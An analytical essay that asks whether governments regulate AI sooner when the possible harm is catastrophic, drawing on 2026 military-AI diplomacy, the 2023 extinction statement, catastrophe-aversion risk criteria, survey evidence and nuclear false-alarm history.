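# Does the severity of possible AI harm make governments willing to regulate?

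## The argument from severity, premise by premise

Supporters of the argument from severity expect governments to accept earlier and stricter rules on artificial intelligence (AI) where the worst outcome is larger and harder to undo, and to leave the everyday mistakes of deployed systems for later. Two events in one week of November 2026 gave the argument mixed support. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A United Nations conference in Geneva ended without opening treaty talks on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

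Whether that week supports or weakens the argument depends on what counts as a severe harm and how much a government must do to be considered willing to regulate.

### Severity and its neighbours

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. It has two parts, scale and irreversibility. Scale is the number of people a harm reaches and how much each of them loses. A nuclear exchange that hits whole countries is larger in scale than a wrong tax demand that hits one household. Irreversibility is the degree to which nobody can undo the harm or compensate for it afterwards. A death is less reversible than a wrong tax payment, which the tax office can refund with interest.

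Probability is the chance that the harm occurs over a stated period or number of uses, for instance one failure in every 100 launches. Expected harm combines the two:

expected harm = probability × size

A one-in-a-million chance each year of killing ten million people amounts to ten expected deaths a year, the same as a machine that kills ten people every year. The first harm would be far more severe if it happened, and anyone who argues from severity has to explain why governments would treat the two differently.

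Urgency, a separate matter, is how soon people must act for the action to help. A distant harm can be urgent. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that even if AI systems smarter than humans are a couple of decades away, that is little time to build global institutions. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems that voters or officials think important, and a severe harm can rank very low. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave the example of a large asteroid strike in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Such a strike has happened before and could end the species, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing another because they think it improbable and have other priorities.

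The comparison is between catastrophic harm and recurring error. Catastrophic harm is a single event or chain of events that kills or ruins very many people (each law or author sets its own threshold). A recurring error is a mistake that a deployed system makes repeatedly, harming one person or a few each time. Brauner and Chan cited the Dutch tax administration, which wrongly accused families of fraud based on AI-generated risk profiles and demanded large repayments. This pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty. Recurring errors can therefore add up to a great deal of harm, and they count as less severe only because severity is measured per event.

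### How to tell whether a government is willing

Political will is a government's readiness to accept burdens and limits on itself or its firms. Nobody can observe it directly, so it has to be inferred from what governments do, and some actions are much less burdensome than others. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most burdensome.

| Evidence | What the government does | What it costs to go back on it |
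|---|---|---|
| Statement | An official speaks in favour of a limit | Some embarrassment |
| Vote | A delegation supports a resolution | A visible change of position, with no legal duty broken |
| Voluntary pledge | The government, or its firms, sign a text without legal force | Complaints from the other signatories |
| Enacted law | A legislature makes the limit binding at home | A repeal, with the debate that goes with it |
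| Binding treaty | The state owes the limit to other states | Formal withdrawal, or open breach |
| Enforcement | Authorities inspect, fine or shut something down | A decision to let known violations pass |

The order is rough. A treaty without inspections may restrain a state less than a domestic law with heavy fines.

The Shenzhen understanding is at the bottom of this ladder, and the two governments described it differently. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, Trump told the same summit that the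 United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

In the Geneva case, governments had made some progress towards regulation and then stalled. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). But the Geneva conference decides by consensus, and big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed binding rules (Cyprus Mail, *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, 2026). A state that does not build the weapon gives up little by voting to limit it, so counting votes will overstate political will unless one also asks which voters would have to give something up.

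### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some uses of AI could cause very large harm that nobody can undo.
2. The larger and less reversible a possible harm, the more readily governments accept limits to prevent it.
3. That readiness survives rivalry between states and the pressure of a crisis.
4. No cheaper measure lowers the risk enough to make the limit unnecessary.

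Conclusion: rules on such uses come sooner, and bind harder, than rules on recurring errors.

A modest form of premise 1 is fairly safe. Richards and colleagues, who think human extinction by AI extremely unlikely, still accept that AI built into autonomous nuclear strike technology could behave unexpectedly, with drastic consequences. They add that the more likely cause would be a flawed and not very clever system. A reader can therefore accept the premise while doubting that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, will ever exist.

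The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which makes a comparison with other things held equal, though they seldom are. The largest harms tend to have no track record, so their probability is open to dispute. A government can agree that an outcome would be the worst imaginable and still do nothing because it does not expect it to happen. A fair test would compare harms that officials considered roughly equally likely. If that is not possible, a study should at least establish how likely officials thought each harm was.

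Premise 3 was disputed as early as June 2023, when Nature argued in an editorial that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete for it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. If that is right, the fear that premise 2 relies on also works against premise 3. Bessent, by contrast, said that competition would not affect the Shenzhen understanding, though so far this is only a forecast. In the same interview, however, he called the technological lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

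A limit means giving up some military or commercial advantage, and premise 4 fails wherever a government can get most of the safety while giving up less. Richards and colleagues offered one such alternative, which is to wait and watch. An AI system that could do without people would need automated mines, power plants, shipping and chip factories. Each would take years to build and would give people a point at which to intervene. This is a reasonable reply to calls for early restrictions on superintelligence, provided the warning arrives in time and somebody has the authority to act on it. It is a much weaker reply for a nuclear warning system, where the harm could follow from a single decision.

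The conclusion claims both that rules will come sooner and that they will be more binding, but the first can be true without the second. Heads of government can issue a nonbinding statement about nuclear weapons in an afternoon, while a law on benefit fraud software takes years to pass but can then be enforced in court.

### Will governments act, or should they?

Every premise except the first can be read as a prediction that governments will accept limits where harm is severe, or as a normative claim that they should. The evidence for the prediction is the record of what governments have signed and enforced, while the normative claim rests on moral argument. The two are easy to confuse, because people who believe governments ought to act on a danger are inclined to expect that they will. The opposite mistake is to infer from a government's inaction that the danger did not deserve action.

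Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, stated the normative version most clearly. Their rule is that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone may safely ignore it. They drew on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who noted that sensible institutions set their tolerance for mistakes by how much harm the mistakes do. Emergency rooms run heart tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one person with a failing heart is far worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

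Their main historical example also shows how far the two readings can diverge. In January 1986 engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned that freezing weather could make the seals fail. They had written to managers about the danger six months earlier. The managers at first recommended a delay, but after NASA officials objected, they overruled their own engineers. Challenger exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. Nobody in that dispute can have doubted the severity of a failure, since the shuttle had no means of crew escape. They disagreed about its probability. NASA's management said that it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. Under Price and Connelly's rule, severity should have settled the matter,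 but it did not. This was one agency with a launch schedule, and a legislature might behave differently, but the case is a reason not to assume that governments will act on severity because they ought to.

### The rival claim

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. It compares rules on catastrophic uses with rules on recurring errors, but none of the premises covers recurring errors. The argument must also assume that nothing else about small, frequent harms makes governments more willing to regulate than severity does.

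The rival claim denies this, holding that recurring errors move governments more because they have victims, can be counted and can be taken to court. A family that has lost its benefits can complain to a newspaper or a member of parliament. Researchers can count the errors and see whom they affect. Brauner and Chan described a health system's algorithm that was meant to allocate care by need but used past spending to measure need. Less money had gone to Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them, and anyone with the data could show this. A judge can then order a remedy, but no one can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened.

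Just Security's *Weighing the Risks*, a commentary on the debates of 2023, gives some support for this. It treats bias, privacy and the exploitation of workers as policy problems that governments can best address with existing tools such as regulations and standards. For uncontrollable AI, it says private safety research and careful development of new models are likely to help most. But this is evidence about the tools governments have, and they may choose not to use them. The advantage of having victims also shrinks when the victims do not know what happened to them, as may be true of a patient whom an algorithm ranked too low.

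### The statement of May 2023

An open letter of March 2023, signed by Elon Musk and others, called for a halt to work on the most advanced AI systems and set off the public dispute, according to Just Security. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Leaders from Meta did not sign. A short preamble said that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

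The sentence is a normative claim about what should be a priority. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, came closer to a prediction in the press release, where he said that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risks of nuclear war and should now make the same effort for AI. The argument relies heavily on that precedent, and judging whether it is strong enough requires evidence from the history of arms control rather than a list of eminent signatories.

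Two weeks before the statement, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had already urged people to attend to the problems of today and to recognise science fiction presented as science. After the statement, the complaint that Brauner and Chan, who had helped to draft it and collect signatures, heard most often was that it distracted from present harms. Others called it an industry ploy. Brauner and Chan replied that most of the signatories were academics outside industry. One of the critics, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, was a vice president at Google.

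TheZXcharge that talk of extinction distracts from known harms depends on whether attention is scarce. Price and Connelly thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. Richards and colleagues answered that governments pass only so many laws a year, and claimed that putting extinction first may weaken work on known harms, but not the other way round. They named no bill that talk of extinction had displaced, so their argument rests on plausibility. They were more concrete about how rules for one kind of harm can hinder work on the other. Limits on the open release of AI models make sense against a system that might escape control, but could obstruct efforts to increase transparency or counter monopoly. Brauner and Chan saw more overlap, arguing that both kinds of harm arise from designers who cannot make systems behave reliably as intended and firms that compete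 with little accountability, and that independent audits would help with both.

They also disagreed about probability. Richards and colleagues compared the case for priority to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs every other concern however unlikely it is. Price and Connelly's rule does not require an infinite loss. They took commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk where the species is at stake. Even that bound is generous, since a one-in-ten-million chance of losing eight billion people comes to 800 expected deaths. To match the expected deaths implied by the risk NASA's managers said they would accept for a crew of seven, the chance would have to be about 1 in 114 trillion. It is also unclear whether the equivalent of a single flight would be a year, a new model, or a decision to deploy one.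 Richards and colleagues called extinction extremely unlikely but gave no figure, so their estimate cannot be compared with either threshold.

The critics were willing to agree with the signatories on one rule. Richards and colleagues wrote that everyone could probably agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

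## Is one disaster worse than many small harms with the same total?

If premise 2 is a claim about what governments should do, it needs a reason to treat a rare disaster differently from regular small accidents with the same expected toll. Suppose system A kills ten people a year, one at a time. System B has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million people at once, and otherwise harms nobody. Both have an expected toll of ten deaths a year. If a government can shut down only one, does it have any reason to shut down B rather than A?

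One way to write down an answer is to weight each event by its number of deaths, N, raised to a power a:

weighted toll per year = events per year × N^a

System A scores 10 for any value of a, since one raised to any power is one. System B scores 1/100,000 × 1,000,000^a, which rises steeply with a.

| a | System A | System B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.63 | about 6 percent |
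| 1 | 10 | 10 | the same |
| 1.2 | 10 | 158 | about 16 times |
| 2 | 10 | 10,000,000 | a million times |

If a is above 1, one event with many deaths counts as worse than the same number of deaths spread over many events. This is called catastrophe aversion. An a below 1 means the opposite, which *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), a review of the economics and psychology of the question, calls catastrophe acceptance. Raising a from 1 to 1.2 makes the case for shutting down B 16 times as strong.

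The answer also depends on what counts as one event. The Dutch tax administration's false accusations of fraud could be counted as tens of thousands of separate errors or as a single failure of one scoring system. The formula doesn't determine which is right, but at a = 1.2, harm to 10,000 families weighs about six times as much if it is counted as one event rather than 10,000.

Ordinary judgement does not settle the value of a. The US president and vice-president travel separately so that one crash cannot kill both. If each flight has a chance p of crashing, the expected number of deaths is 2p whether they fly together or apart, but flying apart cuts the chance of losing both from p to p². The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, imagined a family of four who must fly when one of four aircraft is defective and nobody knows which. He thought they should all board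 the same one, because then nobody would be left to grieve. Both choices depend on what happens to the survivors, but they are opposite because a country needs a successor and a family wants no one left behind. This suggests finding the reasons for the weight before choosing a number for it.

### What safety regulators have done

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets a at 1, so an agency multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed sum per life. The US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million when Rheinberger and Treich wrote, which would make shutting down either system worth $80 million a year.

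Regulators of chemical plants and dangerous cargo have often used frequency-number curves instead. Such a curve shows, for each number N, how many times a year an activity is expected to cause an accident that kills at least N people. Both axes are logarithmic. The regulator draws a straight limit line, and an activity exceeds the limit if its curve rises above the line at any point. The line's slope depends on the regulator's attitude to large accidents. A neutral regulator requires accidents with ten times the deaths to be ten times rarer, and a regulator averse to large accidents requires them to be rarer still.

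The Dutch chose a steep line for routes that carry dangerous goods, where an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer. A decree in the official journal, the Staatsblad (2013), set guide values of 1 in 10,000 a year for accidents with ten or more deaths and 1 in a million for those with 100 or more. A notice in the government gazette, the Staatscourant (2012), gives 1 in 100 million for 1,000 or more. A report from the Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2009) found European practice converging on the same steepness for major accidents, starting from 1 in 1,000 a year for an accident with one death.

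The British criterion is a single point rather than a line. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, classes an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The line in the Danish report would set the limit for 50 deaths at 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter. The British figure came from ministers' judgment that the risk from a cluster of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, was just tolerable after improvements, rather than from a theory of how to count deaths.

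Taken literally, the British criterion would permit system B, because 1 in 100,000 is rarer than 1 in 5,000. Judging larger accidents requires extending the criterion's single point into a line. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major-hazard sites and since withdrawn, assumed the neutral slope. With that slope, the limit for a million deaths is 1 in 100 million a year, which B exceeds a thousandfold. The limit for single deaths is one accident in a hundred years, and A, with ten accidents a year, also exceeds it a thousandfold. If the Dutch transport line is extended in the same way, A again exceeds the limit a thousandfold, but B exceeds it a billionfold. This comparison shows only what each slope implies, because neither country designed its criterion for accidents that kill a million people, and HSE regarded its own as directly applicable only to major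 industrial installations.

Policy in Britain and the Netherlands has moved away from explicit aversion to disasters. HSE told its inspectors that recent research had questioned the use of such aversion, and that they should be guided by expected deaths. It also said its policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were a concern only because many people might die together. Companies were to make the cheaper improvements voluntarily. In the Netherlands, the Environment and Planning Act replaced the test of group risk with zones for fire, explosion and toxic cloud, according to *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* by NIPV, the Dutch institute for public safety. The law on transporting dangerous goods stayed in force, as *External safety under the Environment and Planning Act* by the law firm Stibbe explains.

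Even before that change, the Dutch state did not treat all disasters the same way. A Dutch thesis, *How safe is safe enough?*, points out that the criteria for hazardous industry penalised one large accident more than many small ones with the same total deaths, while the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences gave every death equal weight. Yet a flood can kill far more people than an accident at a chemical plant usually can. It is hard to find a principle that would justify this difference, so a government's adoption of one of these criteria is poor evidence that it has thought through the moral question.

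### Reasons to give the disaster more weight

When system A kills people, the rest of society keeps functioning. Insurers pay out, courts decide who was at fault, and engineers look for the defect. Rheinberger and Treich note that an extreme event can destroy these institutions. The courts would probably not be running after a large asteroid strike, and the Maldives could hardly insure in full against the sinking of their islands. The prospect of collapse also makes these institutions less effective beforehand. The threat of lawsuits does less to make a firm careful if it runs system B rather than A, because it could never pay for a million deaths.

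This is a good reason to regulate B in advance, but it does not require a weight above 1. If the loss of hospitals and courts leads to further deaths, those deaths belong in the total, so the totals for A and B were never equal. It is also unclear how large an event must be before institutions fail. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans over about three years, and the country's courts and insurers kept working. A million deaths in one city in one afternoon might make them fail. The argument therefore supports extra weight above some threshold rather than a smooth curve such as N^a, and the threshold depends on where and how quickly people die as well as how many.

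The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he saw it between the two wars, because survivors can rebuild, while extinction also rules out everyone who might have lived later. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that humanity's potential is at least 10^16 lives of normal length. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, a yearly extinction risk of one in a quadrillion is as bad as all the harm system A does.

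That calculation is also the main reason to doubt the argument. If a one-in-a-quadrillion risk equals ten certain deaths, such risks would outweigh almost any ordinary policy concern, which is close to Richards and colleagues' complaint about Pascal's wager. The argument also assumes that bringing happy people into existence makes the world better and that the future would be good, and many people reject these premises or have never considered them. Parfit's argument gives no special weight to a million deaths from system B unless they make extinction more likely, and it would take 8,000 such disasters to kill everyone now alive.

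#### Keeping the choice open

Irreversibility can matter even to someone who counts every death equally. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible decision has a hidden drawback if better information is on the way. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to license a system for five years. The system is equally likely to be safe and save six lives a year, or to be faulty and kill four people a year. After one year of testing or use, everyone will know whether it is safe.

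- If nobody can revoke the licence, granting it now saves ½ × 30 − ½ × 20 = 5 lives on average.
- If the regulator waits a year and then licenses the system only if it is safe, the average is ½ × 24 = 12 lives.
- If the regulator can revoke the licence after a year, granting it now saves ½ × 30 − ½ × 4 = 13 lives.

If the licence is irrevocable, it is better to wait, even though licensing at once would save lives on average. The difference of seven lives is the option value of waiting. If the licence can be revoked, it is better to go ahead. The example doesn't assume a fear of disasters or use any weight above 1, so most objections to catastrophe aversion don't apply to this argument.

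Waiting helps only if the regulator learns something in the meantime. A year of running system B without an accident would show almost nothing, because a version a thousand times more dangerous would also get through the year 99 times in 100. Evidence about B would have to come from tests, failed components or near misses. Regulation can also do irreversible harm, since people whom a safe system would have saved die during the year of waiting. The calculations above already include these deaths, at six a year. If a safe system saved more than 20 lives a year, the regulator should grant even the irrevocable licence at once.

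The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned these ideas into two rules. He rejected the strong precautionary principle, which requires regulators to act against a possible harm without waiting for proof. Regulation also creates risks, so the principle forbids both acting and not acting. Under his narrower irreversible harm precautionary principle, regulators should pay something extra to keep their options open when a harm cannot be undone and knowledge is improving. Under his catastrophic harm precautionary principle, they should take the expected cost of very unlikely disasters seriously and, in its stronger versions, pay a premium to avoid them, much as a household pays for insurance.

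Sunstein defended the premium with an example that Rheinberger and Treich recount. One environmental problem has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has an even chance of killing 400, and a third will certainly kill 200. All three have an expected toll of 200. Sunstein would deal with the first problem before the others because he thinks losing about two-thirds of the American population is far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. This is plausible, but mainly because the country would no longer function, so it may be the same argument as the one about institutions. His rule on irreversible harm has a different weakness, which is that almost every choice is irreversible in some respect. When a factory closes, for example, its skilled staff scatter. The regulator therefore still has to compare how much each option would permanently destroy.

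#### Looking only at the worst case

Maximin is the rule that one should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In a year, system A kills at most ten people and system B could kill a million, so maximin ranks A above B. It would do so even if B's chance of killing a million were one in a trillion. It would also rank a system that was certain to kill 999,999 people every year above B. The objection that maximin ignores probability seems decisive as long as the probabilities are known. The economist John Harsanyi illustrated it in 1975 by observing that a person who followed the rule could never cross a street.

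Maximin is usually defended as a rule for cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities, and the largest harms tend to be of that kind. Some officials have found this reasoning appealing. HSE wrote that society regards some risks as unacceptable because their consequences are too extreme, however unlikely they are. In the same passage it reported the complaint that basing decisions on worst cases systematically overestimates risks, alarms the public and achieves safety at disproportionate cost. A ban may also have a terrible worst case of unknown probability, for example if the banned research would have produced the vaccine for the next pandemic. Maximin then can't clearly settle the choice unless someone can say which disaster is worse.

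Catastrophe aversion is a milder view. A catastrophe-averse regulator, in Rheinberger and Treich's sense, considers the whole range of outcomes and how likely each is. Price and Connelly's rule is similarly mild. Under it, a more disastrous failure must be more improbable before anyone may ignore it, though the rule doesn't specify how much more improbable. At a = 1, a failure that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, while under the Dutch line it must be a hundred times rarer.

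### The conflict with an equal spread of risk

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney pointed out in 1980 that even a mild aversion to catastrophe conflicts with sharing risk equally. Suppose a hazard will kill one of two workers on average. If one worker takes all of the risk, exactly one person dies. If each faces an independent one-in-two chance of death, there is a one-in-four chance that both die and a one-in-four chance that neither does. The expected toll is one death either way, but a regulator who wants to avoid multiple deaths at once has to prefer the arrangement in which one worker is certain to die.

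Keeney's result, as Rheinberger and Treich explain, assumes that each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. Without that assumption, a coin toss could decide which of the two workers dies, giving both an equal chance while ensuring they never die together. Few real hazards can be arranged like that. Systems A and B could each threaten every citizen equally, so the conflict between sharing risk equally and avoiding catastrophe does not decide between them as they stand. It matters when a government tries to make B less catastrophic. Moving a dangerous plant from a city to a village lowers the largest possible death toll, but if the expected toll stays the same, the villagers now bear all of it.

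In an experiment that Rheinberger and Treich review, Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to imagine 100 islanders exposed to a fatal disease and a limited supply of serum. Participants could give everyone the same dose, leaving each islander with a 10 percent risk of death, or give all the serum to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5 percent risk and the 50 southerners with 15 percent. The expected toll was ten deaths either way, and all but one of the participants chose equal doses. Equal doses make the death toll more variable, so Rheinberger and Treich count this as a choice in favour of catastrophe. But the difference is tiny, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths for equal doses and 2.96 for unequal ones. The participants were almost certainly choosing fairness, so we can infer very little from the result about how they would feel about system B.

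### What people choose when asked

Most of the evidence is similar. Of the 19 findings on risks to life that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, three to aversion and three both ways. Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70 percent chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though the other choice would have cut expected deaths by 10 percent. Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people in London about deaths on the Underground. Twenty percent thought 25 to 30 deaths in one accident worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 percent thought the separate accidents worse. Rheinberger's study of road accidents estimated a = 0.84. At that value, system B would count about 11 percent as much as system A, but his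 participants compared accidents with one to six deaths, so extrapolating to a million deaths is unreliable.

Participants were more averse to catastrophes when the hazard was nuclear power, which evokes dread, or when they held public office. Hubert and colleagues found strong catastrophe aversion among 22 senior French administrators. In Sweden, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each, while public administrators were split, with about 40 percent on each side and the rest indifferent. Officials run governments, so this difference may matter more for regulation than the majority in the table. But the French sample was small, and Rheinberger and Treich caution that those officials were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind.

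Wording can reverse people's answers, which makes it difficult to treat those answers as a settled moral view. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and respondents choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. When the question gave the number of people saved, 72 percent chose the certain result, but when it gave the number of deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble, which risks the larger disaster. Druckman later gave both numbers in the same question, and 43 percent chose the certain result.

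How much the surveys should count also depends on why people answered as they did. One explanation is psychophysical numbing, the tendency to feel each additional death less as the total grows. If that is the cause, catastrophe acceptance is a failure of imagination, and governments have no reason to defer to it. But some participants in Rheinberger's study explained their choice by saying that a planner should answer for repeated small accidents, whereas a rare large one was a random act. This view of responsibility is defensible, since an official who lets system A run for a year knows that people will die. It is less convincing if someone has warned the official about the large accident. Most of the survey problems also put fewer than 1,000 people at risk, far below the scale at which institutions fail or the future is in question.

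Schubert and colleagues asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst in that order, and those who did then said which step was worse, from none to 80 percent or from 80 percent to all. As Parfit had predicted, most chose the first step. Only 23 percent of the British participants, 19 percent of the Americans and 37 percent of a group of Oxford students thought the step to extinction was worse. But 24 of 28 people who regarded reducing extinction risk as the most important cause thought so.

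In another version of the question, a reminder that survivors could recover and go on to a long future raised the British share to 50 percent. When participants were told the future would have no war, crime or sadness, the share rose to 77 percent in Britain and 67 percent in the United States. The British share also rose, to 47 percent, when the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, but this change had no clear effect on the American share. It seems that most people think first of the victims but can be prompted to think of the future. This gives Parfit some support, but mainly if the future is very good, and participants were told that it would be.

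People can also agree that extinction is terrible without wanting governments to deal with it first. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 63 percent of an American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample had to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. It came ahead of car crashes, which are as close to system A as anything on the list, so the ranking doesn't simply reflect a preference for preventing small accidents.

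The Americans put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 percent (the median answer) and thought it would have to reach 30 percent to become the top priority. In China the figures were 15 and 40 percent. A 30 percent chance of killing eight billion people over a century comes to 24 million expected deaths a year, before counting anyone unborn. In a further experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants how likely the death of an entire city of a million people would have to be to deserve top priority. These participants then set a threshold of 9.5 percent for extinction, compared with 20 percent in a group that had not been asked about the city. But the two groups gave nearly identical answers when asked to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and everyday concerns such as healthcare and education.

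## Small recurring errors that can cause a catastrophe

Systems A and B are easy to tell apart because A kills one person at a time and B does no harm until its one disaster. Many real systems are harder to classify. A missile warning system raises doubtful alarms every week. Nearly all of them take only a few minutes of somebody's attention, but a wrong response to one could start a nuclear war. If catastrophes often begin with errors of this kind, a government can't sensibly regulate the disasters first and leave the errors for later.

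### False alarms in missile warning

In the American warning system of 1980, satellites detected the heat of burning rocket motors and ground radars then tracked the missiles, so each provided a check on the other. When a signal was doubtful, duty officers at four command posts held a missile display conference. If the signal still looked threatening, more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a threat assessment conference. The last step was a missile attack conference, which included the president. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 78 display conferences on possible threats to North America in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. Four alarms in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, and only one of the four involved real missiles, which Soviet forces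 had launched for training. No alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference.

The most convincing alarm came on 9 November 1979, when software sent a simulated Soviet attack to the live displays of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that ran the warning centre. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a posting by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Another of its postings, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), reports that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president on board.

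The alarm of 3 June 1980 began when a chip failed in the equipment that passed NORAD's findings to the other command posts. To check the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. At 2:26 a.m. displays at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD had no screen showing what it was sending, and its own displays looked normal. Three days later, while trying to find the fault, its engineers ran the equipment in the same configuration and set off a second alarm.

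On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. It had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *The man who saved the world*. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. He reasoned that an American first strike would use far more than five missiles, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* recounts. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual.

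Officers recognized the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 from clues that might easily have been missing. In June 1980, the command posts saw different numbers, in patterns that no real attack would produce. In 1983, the alarm showed too few missiles for a real attack. The 1979 alarm offered neither clue. As Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, it showed a full-scale attack and appeared at several command posts, so it did not look like a local glitch. The remaining check was whether the satellites and radars had detected any launch.

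### How the small chances add up

Suppose officers face five serious alarms a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody fatally misjudges it. Over 20 years that makes 100 alarms, and the chance of at least one fatal misjudgment is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100 ≈ 1 percent

That comes to about 1 in 2,000 a year, 50 times the yearly chance of system B's disaster. The result is sensitive to both numbers.

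| Serious alarms a year | Chance of fatal misjudgment per alarm | Chance of catastrophe in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 percent |
| 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 percent |
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 percent |
| 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 63 percent |

Careful reviewers also need time. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how false alarms could lead the United States or Russia to launch. In the model, the chance that officers have still not resolved an alarm after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average time they need. With the most likely values in their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), y is 3.5 minutes. If land-based missiles seemed to be coming during a crisis, American leaders would have about 20 minutes to decide, and officers would resolve all but 0.3 percent of false alarms by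 then. If the missiles seemed to come from submarines, leaders would have about three minutes, and 40 percent of false alarms would still be unresolved.

The study's preprint gives a median estimate of 0.9 percent for the yearly chance of a mistaken launch, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. Over 20 years at those rates, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would range from 0.4 to 77 percent. Part of the uncertainty is whether leaders would launch if a false alarm reached them. Barrett and colleagues found one comparable case in a calm period, in 1995, when Russian leaders did not retaliate after their warning system picked up a Norwegian research rocket. They found no such case during a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which amounts to assuming, without evidence, that leaders would launch half the time.

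#### The assumption of independence

The weakest assumption behind the 1 percent figure is that errors are independent. A 1 in 10,000 chance per alarm might come from two officers who each misjudge one alarm in 100, but only if their mistakes are unrelated. If both look at the same faulty display, the second officer adds no protection, so the chance per alarm is 1 in 100 and the chance of catastrophe over 20 years rises to 63 percent.

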